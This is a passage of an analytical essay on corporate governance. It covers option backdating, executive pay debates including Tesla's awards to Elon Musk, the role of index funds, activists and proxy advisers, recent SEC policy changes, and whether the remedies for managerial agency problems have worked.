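Some managers found a way to profit from their options without improving the company. Erik Lie, a finance professor, noticed that share prices tended to fall before the dates on which companies said they had granted options, and to rise immediately afterwards. He argued in 2005 that unless executives could forecast the whole market, companies must have chosen some of the dates in hindsight.

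Suppose a company's shares stood at $50 in March and $70 in June. If it granted a manager 100,000 options in June but dated them in March, the manager would immediately gain $2 million. Backdating was not illegal in itself, but companies generally hid it. They told shareholders that the options were granted at the market price, overstated their profits, and claimed tax deductions for performance pay that did not qualify.

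Lie and Randall Heron later estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 13.6 percent of option grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, and that 29 percent of companies had done so at least once. From August 2002, executives had to report a grant within two business days, which left much less time to pick a past date with a low share price. Among unscheduled grants at the market price, the estimated share with manipulated dates fell from 23 percent before the change to 10 percent after it. William McGuire, the head of the insurer UnitedHealth, lost his job in the scandal and settled with the SEC for about $468 million.

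Backdating was self-dealing, and the fall to 10 percent is some of the clearest evidence that securities regulation changed what managers did.

Managers could also raise the share price by managing reported earnings. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck, in *Executive Compensation*, argue that managers who do this to meet analysts' forecasts destroy value and erode the integrity of their organisations. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives in the mid-2000s, and more than three-quarters said they would give up some economic value to keep reported earnings smooth.

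It is less certain whether pay in shares causes outright false accounting. Several studies found more accounting trouble where chief executives had more to gain from a high share price. But a 2010 study by Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker compared similar companies and found no such link, and some evidence that companies with stronger incentives had fewer irregularities. Companies that rely heavily on options tend to be young and fast-growing, and such companies may have more accounting trouble however they pay their managers.

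### Jensen's change of mind

Jensen had argued for stronger incentives and believed that share prices were usually right. The internet bubble of the late 1990s made him reconsider. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), he argued that paying managers in shares becomes harmful when the share price is far higher than the business can justify.

Suppose investors value a company at $20 billion, but its managers know it is worth $10 billion. A chief executive with 0.5 percent of the shares would lose $50 million if investors learned the truth. He can delay the loss by making acquisitions that look like growth, cutting useful spending or manipulating the accounts, as happened at Enron. Ma and Shleifer observe that the incentives Jensen had considered essential to good governance were now destroying value.

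Takeovers can't easily correct an inflated share price, since nobody profits from paying $20 billion for a company worth $10 billion. Making managers wait years before they can sell their shares helps if the company's true value becomes known before then. Shareholders who plan to sell soon may not want a correction, because they also benefit from the inflated price. The manager is then aligned with these shareholders at the expense of whoever buys their shares.

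### Who decides what managers earn?

The formula assumes that someone bargains for the shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, two law professors, argued in *Pay Without Performance* (2004) that boards often don't. Directors may owe their seats to the chief executive, and they pay him mostly with other people's money. Bebchuk and Fried thought that managers could raise their pay until outsiders became angry enough to embarrass the board. That gave companies a reason to hide pay in pensions and other hard-to-value benefits.

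Ordinary options fit this account because they pay managers when the whole market rises. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2001 that oil companies' chief executives earned more when the world price of oil went up, a rise they had done nothing to cause. In the study's wider sample, managers received less of this pay for luck when a large shareholder sat on the board.

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that high pay instead reflects competition for talent. If the best manager would make any company 0.1 percent more valuable than the next best would, the difference is worth $1 million to a $1 billion company and $50 million to a $50 billion one. Larger companies will therefore outbid smaller ones, and pay will rise as companies grow. Gabaix and Landier calculated that growth in large companies' market value could account for the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives'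 pay between 1980 and 2003.

Competition for managers doesn't easily explain why executive pay hardly rose between the 1940s and the 1970s, as Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found, even though companies grew a great deal. Bebchuk and Fried's theory doesn't easily explain why pay then soared just as boards were becoming more independent. Competition seems to explain the recent level of pay better, while managers' influence seems to better explain its form, especially pay for luck and backdated options. A manager whose board believes it cannot replace him may also have both talent and power over his own pay.

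### Tesla's 2018 award

In 2018 Tesla gave Elon Musk an option award that became the main test of these ideas in court. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) describes an award in 12 parts, each giving Musk options on 1 percent of Tesla's shares. To earn each part, Tesla had to reach a market value milestone and a target for revenue or profit. The market value milestones ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. Tesla was worth about $59 billion at the time, so ordinary growth would have earned Musk nothing. Excluding shares held by Musk and his brother, 73 percent of the votes cast favoured the award. Musk had earned all 12 parts by January 2023.

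A shareholder who owned nine Tesla shares sued over Elon Musk's pay award in June 2018. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in the shareholder's favour and cancelled the award, which she called the largest for an executive in the history of public markets. She found that Musk had controlled the negotiations even though he had only 21.9 percent of the votes. He had set their pace, and she found no evidence that the directors had bargained with him over the size of the award. They had not compared it with what similar companies paid, and they had left important facts out of what they told shareholders.

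Musk already had a strong incentive to raise Tesla's value, because he owned about a fifth of the shares and stood to gain roughly $11 billion from each $50 billion increase. Shareholders therefore needed to know how much more effort the options would produce. Tesla defends the award by citing a return to shareholders of about 1,100 percent and a change from a $2.2 billion loss to a $15 billion profit, but nobody can say how much of this Tesla would have achieved with a smaller award or none.

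In June 2024 shareholders approved the award again, after receiving a copy of the court's opinion. McCormick refused to let a vote held after the trial change her decision, and she also found the new disclosures misleading. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the award and gave the shareholder who had sued nominal damages. The justices reasoned that Musk could not get back his six years of work, and they did not accept that the rise in the value of his older shares made up for losing his pay. They also held that McCormick had been wrong to expect Tesla's directors to propose a fairer award.

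The justices disagreed about whether anyone had breached a duty, so they decided only that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that they avoided ruling on whether the award was fair. Musk exercised all the options on June 16, 2026, for a paper gain of about $116 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克行权特斯拉2018年薪酬方案 账面收益高达1160亿美元* (2026). He cannot sell the shares until January 2028.

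### The 2025 award

While the appeal was pending, Tesla's directors gave Musk an interim award of 96 million shares in August 2025 and a much larger performance award the next month. The interim award became void in April 2026, after he had won the appeal. Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025) describes the larger award, which covers about 424 million shares, or 12 percent of the company, again in 12 parts. Tesla's market value must reach $2 trillion for the first part and $8.5 trillion for the last.

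Musk must also meet one new operating target for each part. These targets include delivering 20 million vehicles and 1 million robots, putting 1 million robotaxis into service and raising a measure of annual profit from $13 billion to $400 billion. Shares he earns in the first five years vest after seven and a half years, and later ones after ten, provided he still works at Tesla. When they vest, he pays Tesla $334.09 for each, in cash or shares, so like options they are worth something to him only if the share price has risen above that amount. If he meets every target, he could receive shares worth about $915 billion.

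The long wait guards against the problem Jensen described, because a bubble that bursts before the shares vest would wipe out much of their value. The lower milestones are less demanding than they look, since Tesla, worth about $1 trillion, would reach $2 trillion in ten years by growing 7 percent a year. The number of robots is also a poor measure of their quality, although investors would presumably notice if they were bad. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* reports that Tesla valued the performance award at $132.3 billion when it was granted.

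The two main firms that advise large investors on how to vote opposed the award, as did Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Tesla's directors told shareholders that with so many companies competing in AI, they could not risk losing Musk. On November 6, 2025, shareholders approved the award by 1.89 billion votes to 565 million, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Even if Musk's trust voted all 413 million of its shares in favour, 72 percent of the other votes supported the award. Fried, who had argued that managers shape their own pay, told reporters that the shareholders most affected by the award had approved it. International Business Times' *Musk's $1 Trillion Pay Package Requires Tesla Stock to Grow Roughly Sixfold* quotes him as saying he knew of no other public company that had voluntarily held such a vote.

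Musk has said that he cares more about control of Tesla than about the money, and the full share award would bring his stake close to 30 percent. Until he earns the new shares, Tesla's corporate secretary votes them in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, according to 凤凰网. Once he earns them, he can vote them himself, so pay meant to align him with shareholders will also make it harder for them to remove him.

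They have also made him harder to sue. Tesla is now a Texas company, and its bylaws let shareholders bring a derivative suit only if they hold at least 3 percent of the shares, a stake worth about $42 billion at the time of the vote. At the same meeting, shareholders voted three to one against repealing that threshold.

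## Did institutional investors give shareholders their power back?

Boards, takeovers and share pay all offered ways to control managers when shareholders were too scattered to do so themselves. Over the same decades, shares were also moving from households to institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, which hold shares on behalf of others. Institutions held 6.1 percent of American shares in 1950, 28.4 percent in 1980 and 50.6 percent in 2009, according to *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (Gilson and Gordon, 2013). By 2009 they held an average of 73 percent of the shares in the thousand largest companies. The 25 largest institutions alone held 25 percent of Exxon Mobil and 37 percent of Apple.

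Gilson and Gordon trace the growth of institutional investors to retirement saving and to a theory of investing. American policy pushed employers to set money aside for pensions in advance and left workers to save much of the rest through funds. Economists had meanwhile shown that investors can avoid most of the risk from any one company's failure by spreading their money over many companies, which a fund can do far more cheaply than they can.

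The cheapest way to spread money across many companies is an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, and so needs no analysts to choose shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate the business. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that the three firms' average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2 percent in 1998 to 20.5 percent in 2017. Gramitto Ricci and colleagues point out that the three together are now the largest shareholder in almost all of those companies. Index funds of all kinds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies, according to Hu, Bishop and Partnoy's *Mirror Voting* (2026), and they are still growing. *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) reports that in 2025 they took in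 twice as much new money as funds that choose their shares.

### Why large holdings should help

A fight with managers costs a small shareholder far more than she could gain, but it can be worthwhile for someone with a large stake. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and better supervision would make it 1 percent more valuable. An investor who owned 8 percent of it, or $800 million, would gain $8 million, which is more than the nearly $5 million that winning challengers spent on average in 2025.

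Large shareholders can also coordinate more easily, since a dozen fund managers can talk by phone. An index fund cannot sell its shares in a badly run company while that company is in the index, so it can protect its investors only by getting the company run better.

If fund managers owned the shares they vote, the separation of ownership and control would largely have ended.

### The second layer of delegation

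The economic owners of the shares are people saving for retirement. They have delegated to a fund manager, who relies on the company's board and executives. Gilson and Gordon call this arrangement "agency capitalism". A saver in a mutual fund traditionally could not tell the fund how to vote her portion of the shares, or take the votes back. She depends on the executives to run the company and on the fund manager to monitor them, and both may put their own interests first.

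Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on supervising companies and to defer too much to the people who run them. A manager pays for supervision out of his fees, while the benefit goes to the fund's investors.

In the example, the fund's investors gain $8 million. If the manager charges 0.05 percent a year, he earns an extra $4,000 a year. Even if the money stays in the fund forever, that income is worth only $40,000 today at a discount rate of 10 percent. The manager votes $800 million of shares, but he gains only as much as someone who owned $4 million of them outright. He would lose money by spending $50,000 to work out what was wrong with the company.

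Competition between fund managers doesn't solve this. When one manager pays to improve a company, other index funds that own the same company gain just as much, so the manager has no better returns to advertise. Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) add that fund managers want business from the companies whose shares they vote, such as running their employees' pension plans. A manager who hopes to win a company's pension account has a reason not to vote against its chief executive's pay.

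Bebchuk and Hirst found that BlackRock employed 45 people to supervise companies, Vanguard 21 and State Street 12, though each firm held shares in more than 3,000 American companies and thousands more abroad. BlackRock's 45 people had more than 80 American companies each to follow.

### What index managers can do cheaply

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, also law professors, replied that fund managers should be compared with other shareholders. A manager who stands to gain $4,000 a year from one company still has more reason to vote carefully than someone with a few thousand dollars in shares. He also votes at thousands of companies, and much of what he learns at one applies to the others. If he holds $4 trillion of American shares, a rule that makes every company 1 percent more valuable earns his investors $40 billion and brings him $20 million a year at the same 0.05 percent fee. Once he has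 decided, for instance, that all directors should face election every year, he can apply that policy to another company with almost no extra work. A reputation for voting responsibly may also help him attract savers.

This reply is convincing about general rules, but much less so about decisions that require knowledge of a particular business. An index manager in the 1980s could easily have voted against General Motors' huge investment plans if they had been on a ballot, but he would have had little reason to find out what each factory was likely to earn.

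The research roughly fits this division. In 2016 Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim compared companies just on either side of the line between two share indexes. These companies are similar in size, but index funds own more of those on one side. Companies with more index ownership had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. In 2022 Davidson Heath and three colleagues found that index funds were less likely than other funds to vote against managers on contentious questions, and saw little sign that private conversations made up for it. Economists have argued about how best to use the line between the indexes, so both results are open to dispute.

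Large fund managers have changed boards when they made the same simple demand of every company. In 2017 State Street began voting against directors at companies whose boards had no women and had made no progress towards adding any, and BlackRock and Vanguard ran similar campaigns. Gormley and his colleagues later estimated that the campaigns led companies to add at least two and a half times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. This is strong evidence that large fund managers have power over boards, but it doesn't show that the power made savers richer.

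### Activist hedge funds

Gilson and Gordon call small shareholders "rationally apathetic" and institutions "rationally reticent". Institutions will consider a proposal to change a company but seldom make one. This leaves an opening for activist hedge funds, which are private investment funds that may press companies for a new strategy, less spending or a different chief executive.

Managers of activist hedge funds have much stronger incentives. A manager commonly keeps about a fifth of his investors' gains. If his fund owns 6 percent of the $10 billion company and the company's value rises by 7 percent, the fund gains $42 million and he receives $8.4 million. Coffee and Palia (2015) stress that activist funds also invest in only a few companies, so they can study each one closely.

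A hedge fund with 6 percent of the votes can win only by persuading the institutions, which can judge a finished plan with little effort. Gilson and Gordon think the two kinds of investor complement each other. The hedge fund does the research and bears the risk of being wrong, while the institutions decide whether it is right. In 2021, for example, Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02 percent of Exxon Mobil, persuaded shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all supported at least some of them. Rockefeller had needed 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, and a great deal of money, to remove one chairman in 1929.

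In a 2008 paper, Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas examined activist funds' campaigns against almost 900 American companies between 2001 and 2006. Share prices rose about 7 percent more than the market around the time a campaign became public, and they did not fall back during the following year. The funds achieved all or part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. Afterwards, the companies paid out more cash, earned more from their operations and replaced their chief executives more often.

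Critics answered that a year was too short a test, since an activist could raise the share price by cutting research that would have paid off later. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang therefore tracked companies for five years from the start of about 2,000 campaigns and reported in 2015 that neither profitability nor share prices declined.

That result counts against the claim that activists typically ruin companies, but it is weaker evidence that they improve them. Activists choose companies that have been doing badly, and some of these would have recovered anyway. Martijn Cremers and his colleagues matched the targets with similar companies that activists had left alone, and found that the untouched companies recovered more. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure found in 2019 that the long-run gains came mainly from tiny companies. When they gave large companies more weight, they found no significant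 gain. Gains may also come partly from a later sale of the company at a high price, as Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor argued in 2009. The long-run benefit of activism remains unproven for the giant companies that worried Berle and Means.

Activists are also agents with their own interests. *The Agency Costs of Activism* (Coffee, 2017) argues that they often want quick results that index investors do not want, and that a small organised group can get its way over a larger, scattered one. Most campaigns end in a private settlement. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counts 98 campaigns that concluded in 2026, of which six went to a vote, and activists obtained 57 of their 58 board seats by agreement. The institutions that are supposed to judge between activists and managers therefore usually do not vote on the dispute. They still have influence, because directors settle partly out of fear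 of losing a vote, but the large index managers have objected that these settlements exclude them.

In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, Bebchuk and Hirst accept that activism partly makes up for index managers' weak incentives. It cannot do so fully, because an activist targets a company only if the gain is large enough to pay for the campaign.

### Votes on pay and the firms that give advice

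In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave institutions another chance to judge managers by requiring large listed companies to hold a shareholder vote on executive pay at least once every three years. Most hold one annually. The vote is only advisory. Support averages around 90 percent, and only a few percent of companies lose.

Losing a vote on executive pay embarrasses directors. In 2012, 55 percent of the votes at Citigroup went against the pay of its chief executive, Vikram Pandit, who left that October after disagreements with the board. In Britain, which had required such votes since 2002, Fabrizio Ferri and David Maber found that when many shareholders objected, companies often removed terms that rewarded failure. But pay at large American companies kept rising. The votes seem to have discouraged the arrangements that are hardest to defend rather than high pay itself.

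A fund manager who votes at thousands of companies cannot study every pay plan, but he can buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis have more than 90 percent of the market. Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter argue in *Shareholder Democracy Is a Corporate Governance Myth That Won’t Die* that small stewardship teams in effect hand their decisions to advisers who have little accountability to shareholders. The adviser owns none of the shares, so it does not directly lose money when it gives a bad recommendation.

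Researchers disagree about how many votes ISS moves. A paper that Gilson and Gordon cite found that a negative recommendation on a director was associated with a 20.7 percent fall in votes when the company's results and governance did not explain the recommendation. Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan put the effect of a recommendation at only 6 to 13 percent for the median company. ISS's influence is hard to measure because ISS and investors may dislike the same directors for the same reasons.

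In 2016, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen got around this problem by comparing companies on either side of a cut-off that ISS had used. ISS had examined pay more closely at companies whose returns fell below the cut-off, so a company just below it was more likely to get a negative recommendation than an almost identical one just above. They estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support for executive pay by about 25 percentage points, which is rarely enough to defeat a pay plan but does worry boards.

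Boards respond to proxy advisers as well as to shareholders. David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found that many companies changed their pay plans before the shareholder vote to satisfy the advisers' published policies, and that their share prices fell slightly when they did. Investors apparently thought the standard policies suited those companies badly. This looks like the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom found in pay for measurable work, with the advisers' policies as the measure.

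### The government moves against investors' influence

Since 2025 the American government has tried to reduce the power of index fund managers and proxy advisers. Republican politicians and business groups had objected to the 2021 vote at Exxon and to investors' campaigns on climate and diversity. Part of their complaint concerns an agency problem. A fund manager who votes for a climate policy is using other people's shares, and some of those people may care only about their pensions. But the measures also protect company managers from shareholders with conventional demands.

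Federal law lets a shareholder with more than 5 percent of a company file a short form, Schedule 13G, if the shareholder does not seek to influence control. Otherwise it must file the longer Schedule 13D and keep updating it, which would be very burdensome for a firm with thousands of holdings. In February 2025 the SEC took a stricter view of whether investors who press companies on environmental and social matters qualify for the short form. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies. In September 2026 the SEC clarified that routine conversations were acceptable. The next month it ended an investigation of the Exxon vote without charging the three large managers, but warned that joining organised campaigns to elect rival directors could disqualify an investor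 from using the short form.

The large managers had already begun to support fewer shareholder proposals. BlackRock supported 47 percent of shareholders' environmental and social proposals in 2021 and about 4 percent in 2024. It said the later proposals were more intrusive and had less economic merit. That may be partly true, but BlackRock was also under heavy political pressure.

A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes federal and state action against proxy advisers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025, and President Trump ordered a wider federal review the next month. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had told ISS that it had no current plan to challenge the firm under antitrust law. Texas and several other states passed laws requiring advisers to disclose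 more when their advice rests on non-financial reasons or goes against management.

The advisers have done well in court so far. A federal appeals court decided in July 2025 that voting advice is not a "solicitation" of votes, which deprived the SEC of its main legal basis for regulating that advice. Judges have temporarily blocked the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma, largely on free-speech grounds, but have not made final rulings. The SEC sued ISS in 2026, and in November a district court ordered the firm to hand over its clients' identities and voting data, according to Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026).

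Glass Lewis plans to replace its single voting policy with four from September 2027, ranging from one that defers to boards with good financial results to one that stresses sustainability (Gunderson Dettmer, *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model*, 2026). Most of its clients already use customised or specialised policies, which AI has made cheaper to write. If advisers stop offering a single set of recommendations, both they and the investors who used to follow the same advice will have less power over boards.

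### Who may put a question on the ballot?

Since 1942 a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has let shareholders put proposals on the company's own ballot if they meet certain conditions. This saves them the cost of writing to every other shareholder. Most proposals are only recommendations, and most fail, but some have mattered a great deal. Between 2011 and 2014 a Harvard Law School clinic directed by Bebchuk helped pension funds and other investors submit proposals against staggered boards, and about 100 large companies agreed to elect all their directors every year. The managers of those companies lost one of their best defences against takeover.

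Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. In November 2025 the staff largely stopped judging these requests and said they would not object if a company stated that it had a valid reason. Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts only 627 but finds a similar fall of 19 percent. Environmental and social proposals each fell by about a third, while governance proposals rose by 21 percent.

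Companies excluded fewer proposals than they could have. The share that reached a vote rose slightly, to 63.5 percent, perhaps because companies feared lawsuits. Shareholders filed six, after decades with hardly any. When New York pension funds sued AT&T, for example, the company quickly agreed to put a proposal on workforce diversity back on its ballot.

Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9 percent, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026), but Mayer Brown found that the share of proposals winning a majority fell from 14 percent to 7 percent. The samples differ, and average support can rise merely because investors have stopped submitting the least popular proposals.

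In September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the SEC the power to make such a rule, and that proposals now cost companies much more than anyone expected in 1942. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports warnings of a "race to bottom" between states and expects litigation, which could delay any change. A&O Shearman thinks the 2027 season will probably go ahead under the existing rule.

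Without the rule, a small shareholder might have to pay for her own campaign to put a question to the other shareholders. This matters because institutions are much better at voting on questions that others raise than at raising their own.

### Should index funds vote at all?

Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, dated December 2, 2026, an index manager and its client can agree that the manager will not vote, will formally abstain, or will vote only on large matters such as mergers. Managers could already limit their duties by agreement, but the SEC now openly encourages them to consider it.

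If a quarter of the votes disappeared, the rest would count for more, so managers who owned 15 percent of a company would have 20 percent of the remaining votes. Hu and colleagues also estimate that without index funds, about 3 percent of meetings would fail to reach a quorum.

"Mirror voting" avoids the quorum problem. If the other shareholders split 60 to 40, the index fund splits its votes 60 to 40. Hu and colleagues calculated that this would have changed less than half a percent of past results. Copying managers' or proxy advisers' recommendations would have changed many more, especially on contentious questions. Hu and colleagues don't recommend mirror voting, but they consider it the least disruptive of the copying rules they tested.

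The estimate also suggests that index managers' votes have rarely decided the outcome. But most corporate votes are lopsided, and a few close ones, such as the vote at Exxon, can matter more than hundreds of others. Past votes are an uncertain guide to how people would behave under a new rule. Lund and Talley (2026), in *House of Mirrors*, argue that mirror voting would change how investors and managers behave. Someone planning a contest, and the managers opposing her, would know that each vote she bought or won over brought a fraction of an index fund's vote with it. Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, also question whether the method is as neutral as it looks.

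A fund can instead let its own investors decide how its shares are voted, which *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) calls "pass-through voting". BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all offer versions of it. Investors typically choose from a short list of voting policies rather than voting company by company, and if they choose nothing, the manager continues to vote for them. Gramitto Ricci and colleagues suspect that this may merely move power from one set of professionals to another, because professionals write the policies.

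Letting savers choose a voting policy answers the complaint that fund managers impose their politics on them, but it does much less about passivity. A saver with $50,000 in an S&P 500 fund owns less than $100 worth of a typical company in it, and her choice of policy will almost never change the result of a vote. She has even less reason to study the question than the shareholder with $5 million in a single company, who already had too little.

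## Does the whole record show that managers' drift was corrected?

Ma and Shleifer give the most favourable assessment. They think the law curbed self-dealing in the United States while incentive pay, debt and takeovers curbed waste, so the problem has been "reduced". They also think the two sets of remedies depend on each other. Investors won't hand over money that insiders can steal, and even when it is safe from theft, they need a way to stop managers wasting it.

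Ma and Shleifer's claim that the correctives work is modest. They say that nobody can establish what caused the changes in American business after Jensen and Meckling's work, and they compare the United States with other countries rather than with an ideal. The signs they cite are high profits, high share prices, and chief executives who serve shorter terms and age faster.

### What else could explain the good results?

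Companies can become more profitable by wasting less, but also by charging customers more or paying less interest or tax. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that American companies' average markup over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, though other economists dispute their method. Michael Smolyansky, an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated that more than 40 percent of the real growth in large companies' profits between 1989 and 2019 came from falls in interest and tax rates, which better supervision of managers would not have caused.

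Share prices are ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson attributed roughly two-fifths of the rise in the real value of American shares between 1989 and 2017 to shareholders receiving a larger part of what companies produced, mostly at workers' expense, and only about a quarter to economic growth. The correctives may have caused some of that shift, if managers had been paying workers more than they needed to, but the shift moved wealth to shareholders without creating any.

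*The State of U.S. Corporate Governance* (Holmstrom and Kaplan, 2003) compared the United States with other rich countries soon after the Enron scandal. American shares had returned at least as much as European and Pacific shares in each of five periods ending in 2002, the longest starting in 1982. Output per person also grew faster between 1992 and 2000 than in France, Germany, Britain or Japan. In Chicago Booth's *The Glass Is Not Broken*, Kaplan calls the glass "more than half full". But he and Holmstrom say it would be wrong to credit corporate governance with the difference in returns, and conclude only that its faults were too small to stop American companies from doing better than others.

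Returns are a poor measure of how well managers behave, because investors pay less for a company if they expect its managers to misuse its money. Suppose a company could earn $100 million a year but its managers waste $20 million. Investors who want an 8 percent return will pay $1 billion for it, and they will earn that 8 percent even if the waste continues. If the waste stops, the company becomes worth $1.25 billion, a one-time gain of 25 percent. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds about 1.1 percentage points to the annual return. Even a very successful correction would therefore be hard to detect among the other reasons American shares beat Japanese ones.

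Chief executives seem to have come under more pressure. Mark Huson, Robert Parrino and Laura Starks found that large companies forced out their chief executives more often in 1989–1994 than at any time since 1971, and hired more replacements from outside. Kevin Murphy, however, found that the link between dismissals and share prices weakened in the early 1990s. Mark Borgschulte and three colleagues estimated that chief executives lived about two years longer when state laws protected them from takeover, which suggests that the threat of takeover had put them under strain. But their estimate depends on those laws, which some researchers say made little difference to bidders.

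The 1960s complicate the favourable verdict. American output and productivity grew quickly in that decade, when managers were supposedly wasting large sums on conglomerates. Family-controlled companies, which have fewer agency problems, built conglomerates too. John Matsusaka found that investors generally welcomed such acquisitions at the time. So some of what the takeovers of the 1980s undid may have been a mistake shared by owners and managers, rather than agency drift.

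### Did the remedies create new problems?

Most of the remedies depended on another agent. Class actions needed lawyers, boards needed directors whom the chief executive had often helped to choose, and institutional investors' voting power passed to fund managers who gain little from using it well. Paying managers in shares gave them a reason to manipulate the share price. A pessimist could say that the remedies shifted agency problems without solving them.

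That depends on how large the new problems are. If managers waste $100 million a year, and a corrective that costs $10 million prevents $60 million of that waste but causes $20 million of a new kind, shareholders are still $30 million better off. Holmstrom and Kaplan concede that options encouraged shortsighted and sometimes illegal conduct, but think the benefits far outweighed these harms. As evidence, they cite managers' greater willingness to restructure their companies and the performance of the American economy. The economy's performance is weaker evidence, because they had just declined to credit governance with it.

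Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to measure how much fraud remains. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined their accounts closely. From the additional frauds this exposed, they estimated that only about a third of frauds are normally discovered, and that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. They put the annual cost at 1.6 percent of the value of all shares. This is a lot to infer from one auditor's collapse. There is no comparable estimate for the 1920s, so nobody can say whether fraud has become more or less common, but it is hard to call self-dealing and deception solved problems.

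### Whose interests had managers neglected?

The economist William Lazonick thinks the correctives themselves led managers astray. In his account, large American companies used to keep their profits and reinvest them in products and employees, but since the 1980s they have cut jobs and given the money to shareholders. *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014) examined 449 large companies and found that from 2003 to 2012 they spent 54 percent of their profits on buying back their own shares and another 37 percent on dividends. Buybacks tend to raise the share price, which gave executives paid in shares a reason to approve them.

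Jensen had wanted companies with more cash than good projects to pay the excess to shareholders, so the disagreement is partly about whether these companies had better uses for the money. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang pointed out that investors put much of it into other companies. In the decade to 2016, companies in the S&P 500 paid out 96 percent of their profits, but across all listed companies, after subtracting what they raised by issuing new shares, the figure was 41 percent. Companies also deduct research spending before they calculate profit, so one that pays out all its profit may still be spending heavily on research. Large payouts are therefore weak evidence that shareholders have left companies with too little to invest. This reply doesn't answer Lazonick's complaint about employees, because financing another company doesn't give people back the jobs they lost.

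Lynn Stout, a law professor, doubted that shareholders had a single interest for managers to serve. In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), she observed that some shareholders keep their shares for days and others for decades, and that most are also employees, customers and citizens. She argued that managers who try to maximise today's share price favour the most impatient shareholders over the rest. In earlier work, she and Margaret Blair proposed that the board act as an impartial authority over everyone who commits money or skills to the company.

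Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, defends shareholder ownership as the least bad arrangement. Managers already have much practical control, and he thinks giving them formal control too would free them to pursue their own aims. Employees and lenders can protect themselves to some extent through contracts, whereas shareholders have only their votes and a claim on what is left after everyone else is paid. This is a good reason to let shareholders choose the board, but it doesn't show that employees are safe, because, as Shleifer and Summers argued, they rely on some promises that no court would enforce.

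Diamond, in *The ‘Corporate Governance’ Myth*, rejects the idea of principals and agents altogether. He argues that large investors and senior executives who own shares form a single class that runs companies for profit. If he is right, there was never much drift to correct. His view is hard to reconcile with the hostile takeovers, in which investors spent billions to remove executives who fought to stay, though paying executives in shares has since made it more plausible.

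Diamond also describes a case in which the law enforced shareholders' interests against people who had openly chosen other aims. The founders of Craigslist, a classified-ads website, wanted to run it mainly as a service to its users. eBay, a minority shareholder, sued, and in 2010 a Delaware judge rejected a policy of not maximising the company's value for its shareholders. Whether the founders had drifted depends on whether their principal was eBay or the site's users.

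Chief executives have changed their public position on whom companies should serve. In 1997 the Business Roundtable, their lobbying group, declared that managers' and directors' main duty was to shareholders. In 2019 it said companies also had responsibilities to employees, customers and communities. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whose chief executives had signed the 2019 statement who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. Directors would normally expect to vote on a real change in a company's purpose, so the statement probably changed little.

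### Did control move elsewhere?

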